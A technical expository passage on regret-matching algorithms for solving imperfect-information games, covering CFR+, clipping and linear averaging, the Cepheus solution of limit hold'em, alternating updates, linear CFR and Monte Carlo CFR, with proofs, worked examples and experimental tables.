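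Burch gives an example of how badly regret matching can do. There are two actions, left and right. For the first N iterations left is worth 1 and right is worth −1, and for the next N iterations the values are the other way round. Take N = 50:

- *Regret matching* starts with both actions at probability 1/2. It then chooses left on all the remaining 99 iterations, because the regret for right falls to −99 by iteration 50 and becomes positive only after iteration 100. The total payoff is −1. A plan that switches once earns 100, so the tracking regret is 101.
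- *RM+* gives right a probability of 2/3 on iteration 52 and uses it exclusively from iteration 53. The total payoff is 96.3 and the tracking regret is 3.7.

The external regret of regret matching here is only 1, which is almost perfect by that measure, because neither always playing left nor always playing right would have earned more than 0.

The bound on exploitability comes from external regret, so a better tracking bound does not by itself tighten it. A fast response should still help in self-play, because the best reply changes as the opponent's strategy changes. Burch notes that other learning rules, such as AdaNormalHedge, have a better tracking regret bound than RM+, growing with √(kT) rather than k√T.

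### Why linear averaging needs clipping

CFR+ adds instantaneous regrets with equal weight but gives the strategy from iteration t weight t when averaging, so the standard link between regret and equilibrium does not apply directly. The proof therefore shows that the regrets would still have been small if those from iteration t had also been given weight t.

1. The weighted regret of action a is the sum of t × rₜ(a) over all iterations. Since rₜ(a) is at most the change in Q, this sum is at most the sum of t × (Qₜ(a) − Qₜ₋₁(a)).
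2. Collecting the terms for each Q turns the second sum into T × Q_T(a) − (Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + … + Q_T₋₁(a)).
3. No stored value is negative, so dropping the bracket can only raise the total. The weighted regret is therefore at most T × Q_T(a), and hence at most TL√(|A|T).
4. The weights 1 to T add up to T(T + 1)/2. Dividing by this total gives a weighted average regret below 2L√|A|/√T.

Tammelin and colleagues proved step 3 with a longer argument. They considered every sequence of changes whose running sums stay at or above zero and whose total is at most some limit B. If such a sequence contained a loss after a gain, moving some of the gain to the position of the loss would increase the weighted sum. The weighted sum is therefore largest for a sequence with no losses, where it is at most T × B.

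To extend the result to a whole game, they imagined a run in which iteration t occurs t times over. Its plain average is the linear average of the original run, and the decomposition theorem of 2007 applies to it as to any other sequence of strategies. Let |I₁| and |I₂| be the numbers of information sets of the two players, L the range of payoffs and |A| the largest number of actions at any decision. The exploitability of the linear average, summed over the players, is then at most

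2(|I₁| + |I₂|)L√|A|/√T.

The bound for CFR+ is twice the corresponding bound for CFR, so CFR+ may need four times as many iterations to guarantee the same accuracy. The last step of the published CFR+ proof also overlooked the alternating updates, an error that Burch and colleagues corrected in 2018.

The proof fails for plain CFR at step 3 because cumulative regrets can be negative, and subtracting a negative bracket adds to the total. Burch's example with N = 50 shows how much it can add. After 100 iterations, the unweighted regret for right is 1, or 0.01 per iteration. Weighting each iteration t by t makes the missed gains in the second half count much more than the losses in the first half. The weighted regret is then 5,001. Divided by the total weight of 5,050, this gives an average of 0.99, which does not fall as N increases.

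Experiments also suggest that CFR with linear averaging fails in self-play, which a hand-picked sequence of values does not prove. In matching pennies with simultaneous updates, linear weights raise the exploitability of the average strategy after ten iterations from 1.14 to 2.54 for regret matching, but only from 0.86 to 1.13 for RM+. In larger games, Tammelin and colleagues found that linear weights make CFR worse and CFR+ better. A likely reason is that CFR's current strategies keep swinging between opposite mistakes, so weighting recent iterations more heavily gives the latest swing too much influence. Under CFR+, later strategies tend to be better than earlier ones, at least in large games.

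### Experiments on each change

Tammelin first tested CFR+ on one-card poker with decks of various sizes, counting the iterations needed to bring exploitability below a thousandth of a bet per hand. The average strategy of CFR+ needed less than a tenth as many iterations as the fastest version of CFR that Tammelin had found for this game. Both algorithms updated the players in turn and walked the full tree, so the difference in speed came from clipping and averaging. The result was similar in a part of no-limit hold'em that started after the first round of betting and allowed three bet sizes.

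The 2015 experiments tested the effects of clipping and averaging separately in Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game invented for research. Each player has one private card, and there are three rounds of betting and about four million information sets after removing equivalent combinations of suits. Tammelin and colleagues ran regret matching and RM+, each with equal and with linear weights in the average. Clipping alone made the average strategy converge faster than CFR's, and adding linear weights made it converge faster still.

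They also tested two kinds of game that have nothing to do with poker. In skewed matching pennies, CFR first reached an exploitability of 10⁻³ on iteration 3,539 and CFR+ on iteration 343. The curves for this game fluctuate a great deal, so the exact ratio means little. The other test used ten games in which each player has 1,000 actions and the payoffs are random draws from a normal distribution. These are the iterations needed, based on the average exploitability over the ten games:

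| Exploitability | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 510 | 83 |
| 10⁻⁴ | not within 10,000 | 331 |
| 10⁻⁶ | not within 10,000 | 4,836 |

CFR+ took four times as many iterations to reach 10⁻⁴ as to reach 10⁻³. At the guaranteed rate of 1/√T, it would have taken a hundred times as many.

Burch measured these rates across more games by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of exploitability against the logarithm of the number of iterations. A slope of −0.5 corresponds to 1/√T and a slope of −1 to 1/T. To limit the effect of fluctuations, the fit used only points that no later point exceeded. Both algorithms updated the players in turn, without which CFR+ loses most of its advantage. Leduc hold'em is a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, and in the Blotto game each player divides 16 units among three contests. The slopes for the last 90 per cent of each run were:

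| Game | CFR, average | CFR+, average | CFR, current | CFR+, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | not run | −1.41 | not run | −1.48 |
| Rhode Island hold'em | −0.85 | −1.50 | −0.15 | −0.77 |
| Random 1,000 × 1,000 | −0.74 | −1.69 | −0.23 | −0.72 |
| Leduc hold'em | −0.66 | −1.52 | −0.33 | −0.31 |
| Blotto | −0.83 | −0.95 | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, skewed | −0.77 | −0.93 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
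| Kuhn poker | −0.80 | −0.81 | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| Matching pennies, skewed | −0.81 | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

In the larger games, the average strategy of CFR+ converges faster than 1/T. Linear weights help make this possible because they make the first iteration's share of the average shrink roughly as 2/T² instead of 1/T. From the slopes for Rhode Island hold'em, Burch estimated that CFR would need about 200,000 iterations to match 1,000 iterations of CFR+. In Leduc hold'em and the random games, CFR would need more than seven million.

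In the smallest games the slopes of the two averages are almost the same. Burch conjectured that the advantage of CFR+ is temporary in every game, lasting until the players have settled on the actions that belong to an equilibrium. Matching pennies fits this conjecture, because after iteration 41 no action had a negative regret under either algorithm, and with nothing to clip the two update rules are identical. Burch did not think the conjecture mattered for choosing an algorithm, because computations in large games end long before that point.

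The thesis also compared CFR+ with methods from mathematical optimisation that have a proven rate of 1/T, better than any rate proved for CFR+. These worst-case rates were a poor guide to which method to use. In Leduc hold'em, the optimisation methods had slopes between −0.87 and −1.0, compared with −1.52 for CFR+. In Kuhn poker they eventually overtook CFR+, but only at an exploitability below 0.01 mbb/g, or one hundred-thousandth of a chip.

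### Cepheus and the solution of limit hold'em

Two-player limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries. That is about a thousand times as many as in any game with hidden information that anyone had solved before. In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially" solved the game with CFR+. They named the resulting program Cepheus.

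An iterative method never reaches an exact equilibrium, so Bowling, Burch and colleagues had to decide how close was close enough. They imagined an opponent who knows the perfect counter-strategy and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a mistake, or about 61 million hands. The result of a hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so even after that many hands, a statistical test at the 95 per cent level could miss an average loss of up to 1.05 mbb/g. They set the target at 1 mbb/g. The best earlier programs were far from it. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of the same article, lists an exploitability of 106 mbb/g for the University of Alberta's 2011 competition program and 37 mbb/g for its closest approximation to equilibrium in 2012.

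Storage was the first obstacle. Storing all the regrets and the average strategy as four-byte numbers would have taken 262 TiB, split equally between the two. Clipping helped because it replaced a wide range of negative regrets with zeros, which compress well. Full passes through the tree also helped because the program could read, update and rewrite whole blocks of compressed data in order instead of jumping between random entries.

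The team compressed the tables in three stages:

1. They multiplied each value by a scaling factor and cut it off to a whole number, which removed digits that the target accuracy did not require.
2. They sorted the public cards and the private hands so that similar situations lay next to each other, predicted each value from earlier ones and stored only the error of the prediction.
3. They compressed these errors, by a factor of about 13 for the regrets and 28 for the average strategy.

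The scaling factor needed careful tuning. In Rhode Island hold'em, Tammelin and colleagues tried eleven factors between 0.25 and 64. All led to the same progress for the first 100 iterations, but four were too coarse to reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations. A factor that is too small can end up using more space, because slower convergence leaves more time for the stored regrets to grow.

The compressed regrets had a final size of 10.9 TiB. Comparing this with the original 262 TiB overstates the effect of compression, because the original figure also included the average strategy. The compressed average strategy took up about another 6 TB during the run.

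The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. The team divided the game after the second round of betting into 110,565 parts and distributed them among 199 machines. The remaining machine handled the start of the game. On each iteration it sent out the probabilities of reaching each part and received counterfactual values, about 2 GiB of data in total. An iteration took 61 minutes on average. After 1,579 iterations, 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computation, exploitability was 0.986 mbb/g. The code is public as the Computer Poker Research Group's *CFR+*.

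The solution also narrowed the value of the game, which is what the dealer wins under perfect play, to between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. Cepheus guarantees at least the lower figure as dealer, and no dealer can win more than the upper figure against it. The gap of 2 mbb/g is Cepheus's exploitability summed over the two positions, about twice the published average.

### The current strategy as the answer

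The team published the current strategy after the last iteration, not an average. Tammelin had observed in 2014 that the current strategy of CFR+ often comes close to equilibrium without averaging. During the hold'em run the team also computed a linear average that left out the first 200 iterations, but they found it more exploitable than the current strategy and discarded it. The size of the difference is uncertain, because Burch later found an error of around 10 per cent in the reported exploitability of the average.

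No theorem covered this choice. The article appeared before the proofs for CFR+, and those proofs concern only the average. They would have been of little practical use anyway, because Burch's tightest bounds on regret in hold'em only limit the exploitability of the linear average after 1,579 iterations to about 630 big blinds per hand, summed over the players, and no player can lose more than 24 in a hand. The claim to have solved the game rests instead on a direct measurement, for which the team calculated the best response to the final strategy with the method that Johanson and colleagues published in 2011. That calculation is valid for any strategy, however it was produced.

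The measurement cannot show whether the current strategy would be a good choice in other games. In Rhode Island hold'em it converged somewhat faster than CFR's average over the whole run, but more slowly than the average of CFR+. In smaller games it did much worse. With the slopes Burch measured in Leduc hold'em, reducing exploitability by a factor of ten takes about 4.5 times as many iterations for the average and about 1,700 times as many for the current strategy. The current strategy seemed to do better in larger games, and hold'em, by far the largest, was the only one in which it kept up with the average. Burch, who had helped to build Cepheus, concluded that relying on the current strategy elsewhere was likely to be "disastrously slower".

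## Updating the players in turn: a flawed proof, its repair in 2018, and the search for an explanation

CFR+ updates the players in turn, and so do nearly all the variants that followed it. On iteration t, player one updates against player two's strategy yₜ and moves from xₜ to xₜ₊₁. Player two then updates against xₜ₊₁ instead of xₜ. Alternation greatly speeds up convergence, but the theorem that small regrets imply a near-equilibrium no longer holds. Tammelin and colleagues used that theorem in their 2015 proof for CFR+. Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm later pointed out the mistake, and Burch and colleagues repaired the proof in 2018.

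When the players update in turn, player one's regrets come from the pairs (xₜ, yₜ) and player two's from the pairs (xₜ₊₁, yₜ), so the average payoffs no longer cancel when the two regrets are added.

### Zero regret without equilibrium

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm gave an example in which the theorem fails completely. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Player one wins 1 from player two if both choose 1, and otherwise nobody wins anything. Player two can always choose 0, so the value of the game is 0. Now suppose that both players choose 1 on odd iterations and 0 on even ones:

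| Iteration | xₜ | yₜ | xₜ₊₁ | Player one's payoff at (xₜ, yₜ) | Player one's payoff at (xₜ₊₁, yₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Player one has no regret, because it wins the maximum on odd iterations and neither choice would have won anything on even ones. Player two has no regret either, because its regrets use player one's new strategy, and it never loses against that strategy. Yet after any even number of iterations, both average strategies choose 1 half the time. Player one could then win 0.5 per game against player two's average by always choosing 1, so the exploitability is 0.5.

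Player one's average payoff is 0.5 over the pairs in the fifth column and 0 over those in the sixth. The difference equals the exploitability that the regrets don't measure.

### The improvement term

Burch and colleagues repaired the theorem by keeping track of this difference. Let ȳ be the average of y₁ to y_T, and let x̄⁺ be the average of player one's updated strategies, x₂ to x_T₊₁. With alternating updates, the two average regrets are

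ε₁ = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − average of u(xₜ, yₜ)

ε₂ = average of u(xₜ₊₁, yₜ) − min over y of u(x̄⁺, y).

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

exploitability of (x̄⁺, ȳ) = ε₁ + ε₂ − average of [u(xₜ₊₁, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)].

The expression in square brackets, the improvement term, measures how much player one gains by moving to the new strategy before player two responds. Burch and colleagues stated the result as an upper bound for equally weighted averages. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, pointed out that it is an exact equality for any iteration weights. In the example above, the average improvement is −0.5 because player one abandons action 1 whenever it is winning.

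Regret matching and RM+ never make that kind of move. Let Q(a) be the positive part of the stored value of action a, and let g(a) be the action's instantaneous regret on iteration t.

1. Since g compares each action with the old strategy, the new strategy earns Σ xₜ₊₁(a) g(a) more than the old one against the same opponent.
2. The new probabilities are Qₜ₊₁(a)/S, where S is the sum of the new values. The improvement is therefore Σ Qₜ₊₁(a) g(a) / S.
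3. The old values satisfy Σ Qₜ(a) g(a) = 0, because a strategy has no regret against itself. Subtracting this sum turns the improvement into Σ (Qₜ₊₁(a) − Qₜ(a)) g(a) / S.
4. An action's Q can rise only if its instantaneous regret is positive and fall only if it is negative. No product in the sum can be negative, so the improvement cannot be either.

If all the new values are zero, the player was already playing uniformly and still does, so the improvement is zero. Burch and colleagues reached the same conclusion by changing one action's stored value at a time. The formula in step 3 comes from Li and Huang, who derived it for RM+.

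In a game tree, a player changes strategy at many information sets at once, so Burch and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game. At a player's last decision, none of that player's later choices can affect the action values, and the new mixture of actions is at least as good as the old one. Actions that lead to this decision are then worth at least as much as before. Repeating the argument up the tree shows that the whole new strategy earns at least as much as the old one.

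For example, in three iterations of alternating RM+ in skewed matching pennies, with the row player first, the row player's probability of heads goes from 0.5 to 0, then 0.8, then 0.88. These changes gain the row player 0.75, 2.40 and 0.04. The largest cumulative regrets are 2.34 for the row player and 2.44 for the column player. These regrets alone would allow an exploitability of (2.34 + 2.44)/3 = 1.59. Subtracting the average improvement of 1.06 leaves 0.53, which is the exploitability of (x̄⁺, ȳ).

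Programs often average x₁ to x_T instead, as the CFR+ procedure described earlier does. In this example that average has an exploitability of 0.91, while simultaneous updates give 1.20. The choice of average soon makes little difference, because with equal weights the two averages differ in only one strategy out of T, which changes exploitability by at most the range of payoffs divided by T. With linear weights the bound is about twice as large.

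### Which algorithms the repair covers

Since the improvement term can only reduce exploitability, the old bounds hold again for the equally weighted average in both CFR and CFR+ with alternating updates. The linear average of CFR+ needed one more step, because the 2015 proof uses a hypothetical run in which iteration t occurs t times. Burch and colleagues built two such runs, one from the pairs (xₜ, yₜ) for player one's regrets and one from the pairs (xₜ₊₁, yₜ) for player two's, and recovered the original bound with the same constant.

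They did not treat discounted regrets. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note that papers on discounted and predictive methods often test alternating versions but prove results only for simultaneous play or for a single learner's regret. Such proofs do not by themselves show that the alternating versions converge.

For discounting, however, the missing step is short. A discount multiplies all the positive stored values at an information set by the same factor, which leaves the strategy unchanged. The discounted values can therefore replace Qₜ in step 3, and their sum weighted by g is still zero. Negative values can be discounted by a different factor, because an action with a negative value still needs a positive instantaneous regret to rise above zero. The improvement is therefore never negative under discounting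 either, and Li and Huang's equality allows any iteration weights. If a proof shows that the regrets are small under the weights used in the average, its guarantee still holds when the players update in turn.

The same reasoning fails for predictive regret matching, which adds a forecast to the stored values before choosing a strategy. The strategy is then no longer proportional to the stored values, so the sum in step 3 need not be zero. Schmid also warns that an arbitrary regret-minimising rule may fail to converge when the players update in turn.

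### How much faster alternation is

The repaired theorem shows that alternation is safe. Its worst-case bound is no better than before, so it cannot explain the speed. Li and Huang measured the difference for RM+ with linear averaging, using 47 matrix games, in which each player makes one choice, and several game trees. The ratios compare the exploitability of the average strategies at the end of the run:

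| Game | Iterations | Simultaneous ÷ alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 47 matrix games (median) | 20,000 | 41 |
| Kuhn poker | 10,000 | 119 |
| Leduc hold'em | 10,000 | 321 |
| Liar's dice, 8,177 states | 10,000 | 8 |
| Liar's dice, 51,176 states | 10,000 | 5.1 |
| Liar's dice, 294,877 states | 10,000 | 3.1 |

A separate set of 50 random matrix games gave a median ratio of 39, and extending the original 47 runs to 200,000 iterations raised their median to 51. Alternation needs two walks of the tree to update both players, while simultaneous updating can do it in one, but a factor of two is small compared with most of these ratios. It matters more in liar's dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, where the advantage of alternation shrank with each larger tree, though three versions of one game are too few to tell whether size is the reason.

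Burch and colleagues suggested that the improvement term might account for part of the benefit. Li and Huang tested this by splitting the speed-up, on a logarithmic scale, between smaller regrets and the improvement term. In the median matrix game, smaller regrets accounted for 60 per cent.

This split needs care, because simultaneous play also produces improvements. On the liar's dice tree with 51,176 states, Li and Huang's figures allow the same calculation for both schedules, with player two's regret measured against player one's new strategy in each case:

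| Average per iteration, in units of 10⁻⁷ | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Player one's regret | 3.78 | 1.16 |
| Player two's regret | 6.71 | 0.92 |
| Improvement, subtracted | 3.84 | 0.93 |
| Exploitability, summed over players | 6.65 | 1.15 |

The improvement is four times as large under simultaneous updates. Alternating updates still do better because both regrets are much smaller, but the equality does not explain why they are smaller.

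### Is alternation a kind of prediction?

A common explanation starts from the fact that, under alternation, player two sees player one's next strategy before choosing its own. This looks like a perfect forecast. Optimistic learning methods, including predictive regret matching, try to make such a forecast and respond to the opponent's next move in advance.

Li and Huang tested this idea by comparing two methods that use the same information. In both, player two learns player one's new strategy xₜ₊₁ and calculates the regrets against it. Alternating RM+ adds those regrets to its stored values permanently. The predictive method adds them only temporarily to choose yₜ₊₁, then discards them and accumulates the regrets against the old strategy xₜ instead. If alternation worked because of the forecast, the two methods should perform about equally well. In the 47 matrix games, the predictive method's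 median final exploitability was 33 times that of alternating RM+, which is not much better than having no forecast.

The problem appears in a family of games with two actions per player. Player one receives *a* if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second and −1 if they differ, where *a* is above 1 and at most 4. Under alternating RM+, player two's stored values grow until the regrets from one iteration barely change the strategy. With stored values of 30 and 20, for example, regrets of +1 and −1.5 move the probability of the first action only from 0.60 to 0.63. Under the predictive method, the stored values shrink almost to zero, so the forecast alone determines the strategy. Because one of the forecast's two entries is positive and the other negative, player two jumps to playing a single action with certainty. Over 60 values of *a*, the predictive method's exploitability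 was between 5 and 154 times that of alternating RM+.

Li and Huang also proved a theorem about this family, but it depends on an assumption. They assume that under alternating RM+, player two's probabilities eventually stay at least some distance η away from 0 and 1, and that player one never again plays an action with certainty. One of two things must then happen:

- The predictive method makes player two play a single action with certainty infinitely often. Each time, the total difference between the two methods' probabilities is at least 2η.
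- Such play stops after finitely many iterations, in which case the theorem does not separate the methods.

Over the second half of 200,000 iterations, the assumption held for all 60 values of a, with η between 0.27 and 0.45, and play with certainty kept recurring. It is a conjecture that both continue forever. Even if they do, the theorem will show only that the two methods follow different paths in these small games, and the difference in speed will remain an experimental result.

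The experiments are also consistent with a weaker link between alternation and prediction. When Li and Huang stored half of the new information permanently and used the other half only as a forecast, the median exploitability was within a factor of 1.7 of full alternation. With three quarters stored, the method came within a factor of three of full alternation on 43 of the 47 games. Advance information about the opponent's strategy seems to help only if enough of it stays in the regrets.

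Alternation's advantage does not seem to come simply from using fresher information. If it did, slightly outdated information should do little harm, but median exploitability was already 2.6 times as high when player two responded to a mixture of 99 per cent new and 1 per cent old strategy. The usual methods in which both players predict also behave differently from alternation. Predictive RM+ with simultaneous updates beat alternating RM+ by a median factor of 7.7 on the better-behaved matrix games, but in Leduc hold'em the methods with two-sided prediction were 19 to 70 times worse. Combining alternation with predictive RM+ beat the better of the two on 37 of the 47 games, so their benefits at least partly add up. These results rule out the standard forms of several explanations, but they do not provide one that works.

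### Faster guarantees for two alternating methods

The proofs of Nguyen and colleagues, from November 2026, show what alternation can guarantee if the learning rule changes slightly. They cover two relatives of predictive RM+:

- *Increasing-regret predictive RM+* (IR-PRM+) adjusts the stored values so that their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, never falls.
- *Half-prediction RM+* updates the stored values as RM+ does, but adds half of the latest instantaneous regret before choosing the next strategy. Ordinary predictive RM+ adds all of it.

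Nguyen and colleagues proved that, for both methods with alternating updates, the exploitability of the equally weighted average falls at least as fast as 1/T. They also proved that the best current strategy profile so far improves at a rate of 1/√T, and that the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium even if the game has several. All three results apply to every finite two-player zero-sum matrix game, but they do not extend to the CFR versions used in game trees.

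The month before, *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* had independently proved the same two rates for IR-PRM+, with simultaneous as well as alternating updates. It showed that the current strategies approach the set of equilibria, but not that they converge to a single equilibrium.

Alternating RM+ still has only the 1/√T guarantee from 2018. Alternating predictive RM+, one of the fastest methods in practice, has no general convergence guarantee, even for matrix games.

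To obtain the faster rate, Nguyen and colleagues changed the definition of regret to fit the order of play. Player one uses both xₜ and xₜ₊₁ against yₜ, but ordinary regret counts only xₜ. The new definition, alternating regret, counts both and compares their combined payoff with that of playing the best fixed strategy twice. Adding the two players' alternating regrets cancels the payoffs from neighbouring steps and leaves 2T times the exploitability of the average, plus a remainder no larger than the range of payoffs.

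They then bounded each player's alternating regret by a constant, plus a term that grows with changes in the opponent's strategy, minus a term that grows with changes in the player's own. With suitable coefficients, the term subtracted from each player's bound is at least as large as the term added to the other's, so the sum of the regrets stays below a constant. Dividing by 2T gives the 1/T rate.

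Among methods that add a fixed multiple of the latest regret, only the one with a multiple of 1/2 satisfies this bound for every bounded sequence of payoffs. Plain RM+, with a multiple of 0, and predictive RM+, with a multiple of 1, both violate it on specially constructed sequences. Such sequences need not arise when two learners play each other, so this does not prove that either method is slow. In one game with three actions per player, however, alternation with a multiple of 0.0001 gave a rate of about 1/√T over a billion iterations, while a multiple of 1/2 gave 1/T. A multiple of 0.0001 is almost plain RM+, so the slower rate suggests that alternation alone may not guarantee 1/T.

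Nguyen and colleagues also found a game, rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that is always worse than the others, in which the current strategies converge with alternating updates but not with simultaneous ones. From a uniform start, the fourth action's unequal payoffs move both players to probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 after one simultaneous update, and they never play the fourth action again. With simultaneous half-prediction RM+, the exploitability of the current strategies then never settles below 1/√3, or about 0.58. With alternating updates, the same method converges to playing rock, paper and scissors equally often.

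## Linear CFR in 2018: giving later iterations more weight in the regrets, with and without sampling

CFR+ gives later iterations more weight in its average strategy, but it weights every iteration equally in the regrets that determine each new strategy. In 2018 Brown and Sandholm showed that this makes CFR+ slow to recover from mistakes that lose a lot. Clipping doesn't help, because it removes only negative regrets, and such a mistake leaves large positive regrets on all the better actions. Brown and Sandholm's solution, linear CFR, gives iteration t weight t in the regrets as well as in the average.

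### A million-point mistake

Suppose a player repeatedly chooses among three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. On iteration 1 the player chooses each with probability 1/3, for an average payoff of −333,333. The regrets are then 333,333 for the first action, 333,334 for the second and −666,667 for the third. The player never chooses the third action again, with or without clipping. But the other two regrets are almost equal, so the player chooses the first action almost as often as the second, although the second is better.

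To see how long this lasts, write a and b for the regrets of the actions worth 0 and 1. The player chooses the better action with probability b/(a + b), so the strategy is also worth b/(a + b). The instantaneous regrets are −b/(a + b) and a/(a + b), with two consequences:

- The difference b − a grows by exactly 1 per iteration. It is 1 after the first iteration, so it is T after T iterations.
- Each change is perpendicular to the current point (a, b), as always in regret matching. The point therefore moves almost along a circle around the origin, with a radius of 333,333 × √2, or about 471,405.

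The player chooses the best action with certainty once a has fallen to zero. At that point b equals the radius, so the difference b − a is about 471,405, which takes about that many iterations to reach. Brown and Sandholm report 471,407 iterations for both CFR and CFR+. After a thousand iterations, the player chooses the best action only 50.1 per cent of the time.

If iteration t has weight t, the difference grows by t instead of 1 and reaches T(T + 1)/2 after T iterations. It has to reach roughly the same number as before, which now takes about 970 iterations, as Brown and Sandholm report. The recovery time is proportional to the square root of the size of the mistake, rather than to the size itself as with equal weights.

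Discarding the first iteration would also fix this example, but in a real game bad actions can turn up throughout a run. A no-limit poker player with $20,000 can risk all of it for a $500 pot, and may be able to do so at many decisions.

### The algorithm and its bound

Linear CFR is CFR with one extra step, which shrinks everything stored so far:

```
ITERATION t
  walk the tree as in CFR, adding to R and S
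  multiply every entry of R and S by t / (t + 1)
```

The contribution of iteration s is multiplied by s/(s + 1), then by (s + 1)/(s + 2), and so on. Just before the last multiplication in a run of T iterations, the product of these factors is s/T. The factor 1/T is the same for every iteration, so it changes neither the next strategy nor the average, and iteration s in effect has weight s. Brown and Sandholm used this form in their experiments because it keeps the stored numbers smaller, which reduces the risk of numerical errors.

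The earlier proof for regret matching needs little change to cover unequal weights:

1. If iteration t has weight wₜ, its instantaneous regrets are wₜ times as large, so the potential grows by at most wₜ²|A|L² instead of |A|L².
2. The weighted cumulative regret of any action is therefore at most L√|A| × √(w₁² + … + w_T²).
3. Dividing by the total weight limits the weighted average regret to L√|A| × √(w₁² + … + w_T²) / (w₁ + … + w_T).

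With equal weights, the last expression is the usual L√|A|/√T. With weight t, the sum of the squared weights is about T³/3 and the sum of the weights is about T²/2, so the bound is 2/√3 times as large. Going by their bounds, linear CFR may need a third more iterations than CFR to guarantee the same accuracy, and CFR+ may need four times as many as CFR. As before, the decomposition theorem extends the result to whole games.

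Brown and Sandholm note that any power of t could serve as the weight. The same formulas show what a higher power would gain and cost:

| Weight of iteration t | Bound, relative to equal weights | Iterations for the same guarantee, relative to equal weights | Iterations in the million-point example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 471,407 |
| t | 1.15 | 1.33 | 970 |
| t² | 1.34 | 1.80 | about 112 |

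Weights that grow too fast would invalidate the convergence guarantee. If a program multiplied its stored regrets by 0.99 on every iteration, the bound would never fall below its value for 199 equally weighted iterations. Linear CFR avoids this because its discount factor, t/(t + 1), approaches 1.

### Why linear CFR doesn't need clipping

CFR+ needs clipping to justify its linear average, because it weights its regrets and its average differently. Brown and Sandholm generalised this argument slightly, showing that an average can safely favour later iterations if the stored regrets have a fixed lower limit, not necessarily zero. CFR has no such limit, and linear CFR doesn't need one because it gives its regrets and averages the same weights, so the standard link between regret and equilibrium applies directly.

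Skewed matching pennies shows how much it matters to weight the regrets and the average strategy the same way. After ten iterations of regret matching, using linear weights only in the average raised exploitability from 1.14 to 2.54. Using them in the regrets too gives 1.24, which removes most of that increase, though ten iterations of such a small game are too few to show any gain from linear CFR.

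Linear weights also shorten the delay that negative regrets cause, as clipping does, but they react more slowly to the kind of change in Burch's example. There, the better action changes from left to right after 50 of the 100 iterations. Regret matching never switches, while RM+ starts using right on iteration 52. With linear weights, the regret for right falls to −2,549 by iteration 50, but each later iteration t adds 2t to it. It becomes positive after iteration 71, so the player switches on iteration 72. The total payoff is 56.9, compared with −1 for regret matching and 96.3 for RM+.

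Brown and Sandholm also tried combining linear CFR with CFR+. The result, LCFR+, weights the regrets linearly and resets negative ones to zero. It has the same theoretical bound as linear CFR, but it did worse than both linear CFR and CFR+ in the games they tested. They didn't explain why. One possibility is that both changes reduce the influence of past iterations on the next strategy, and together they reduce it too much. They got consistently good results from a milder discount, which led to discounted CFR.

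### Monte Carlo CFR

All the algorithms so far traverse the whole game tree on every iteration, which is impossible in the largest games. Monte Carlo CFR, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2009, visits only a random part of the tree on each iteration. The 2007 poker program had already sampled the cards, but that method suited only games in which chance accounts for much of the tree. Monte Carlo CFR is a framework that covers many ways of sampling.

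The most popular is external sampling, which updates one player at a time:

1. At each decision of chance or the opponent, the program draws one action at random, using the current probabilities, and follows only that action.
2. At each decision of the player being updated, it follows every action and calculates the value of the current strategy from the results.
3. It adds each action's value, minus the value of the current strategy, to the stored regret.

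The regrets in step 3 do not need to be multiplied by a reach probability. The walk already reaches each information set with a probability equal to the opponent's and chance's part of its reach probability, so the frequency of its visits weights the regrets correctly.

For example, on the first iteration of Kuhn poker, a walk for player two has a one-in-six chance of reaching the decision where player two holds the queen and faces a bet. The opponent is then equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The regret for calling is +1.5 against the jack and −0.5 against the king, or +0.5 on average. Multiplying this average by the 1/6 chance of reaching the decision gives 1/12, the same as in the full walk. The sampled regrets are therefore correct on average, but a single sample can be far off or have the wrong sign.

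Outcome sampling follows only a single line of play to the end of the game. It has to divide each value by the probability of sampling it, which makes the noise much worse.

Sampling weakens the guarantee as well. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound for external sampling that holds with probability 1 − ρ and is 1 + √(2/ρ) times the bound for CFR. At 95 per cent confidence the factor is 7.3, so reaching the same bound takes about 54 times as many iterations. Sampling is often still worthwhile, because each iteration visits much less of the tree.

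### Noise and clipping

Clipping and linear averaging are easy to add to Monte Carlo CFR, but Burch found in 2017 that the resulting method, Monte Carlo CFR+, performed worse than plain Monte Carlo CFR. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization (VR-MCCFR)*, published what they believed to be the first explicit comparison. In Leduc hold'em, the two methods performed similarly for the first million iterations. After about ten million, the plain version was visibly better, and the gap kept growing.

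Burch blamed clipping partly because a lucky sample can bring a bad action back, however long the run. Suppose each sampled regret for a bad action is equally likely to be +1 or −3. Under regret matching, its cumulative regret after a thousand samples is around −1,000, with a standard deviation of only 63, and the player has long since stopped choosing it. Under RM+, the stored value is positive after 54 per cent of the samples in the long run. The player may still choose the action only rarely if other actions have much larger stored values, but more samples don't remove the error.

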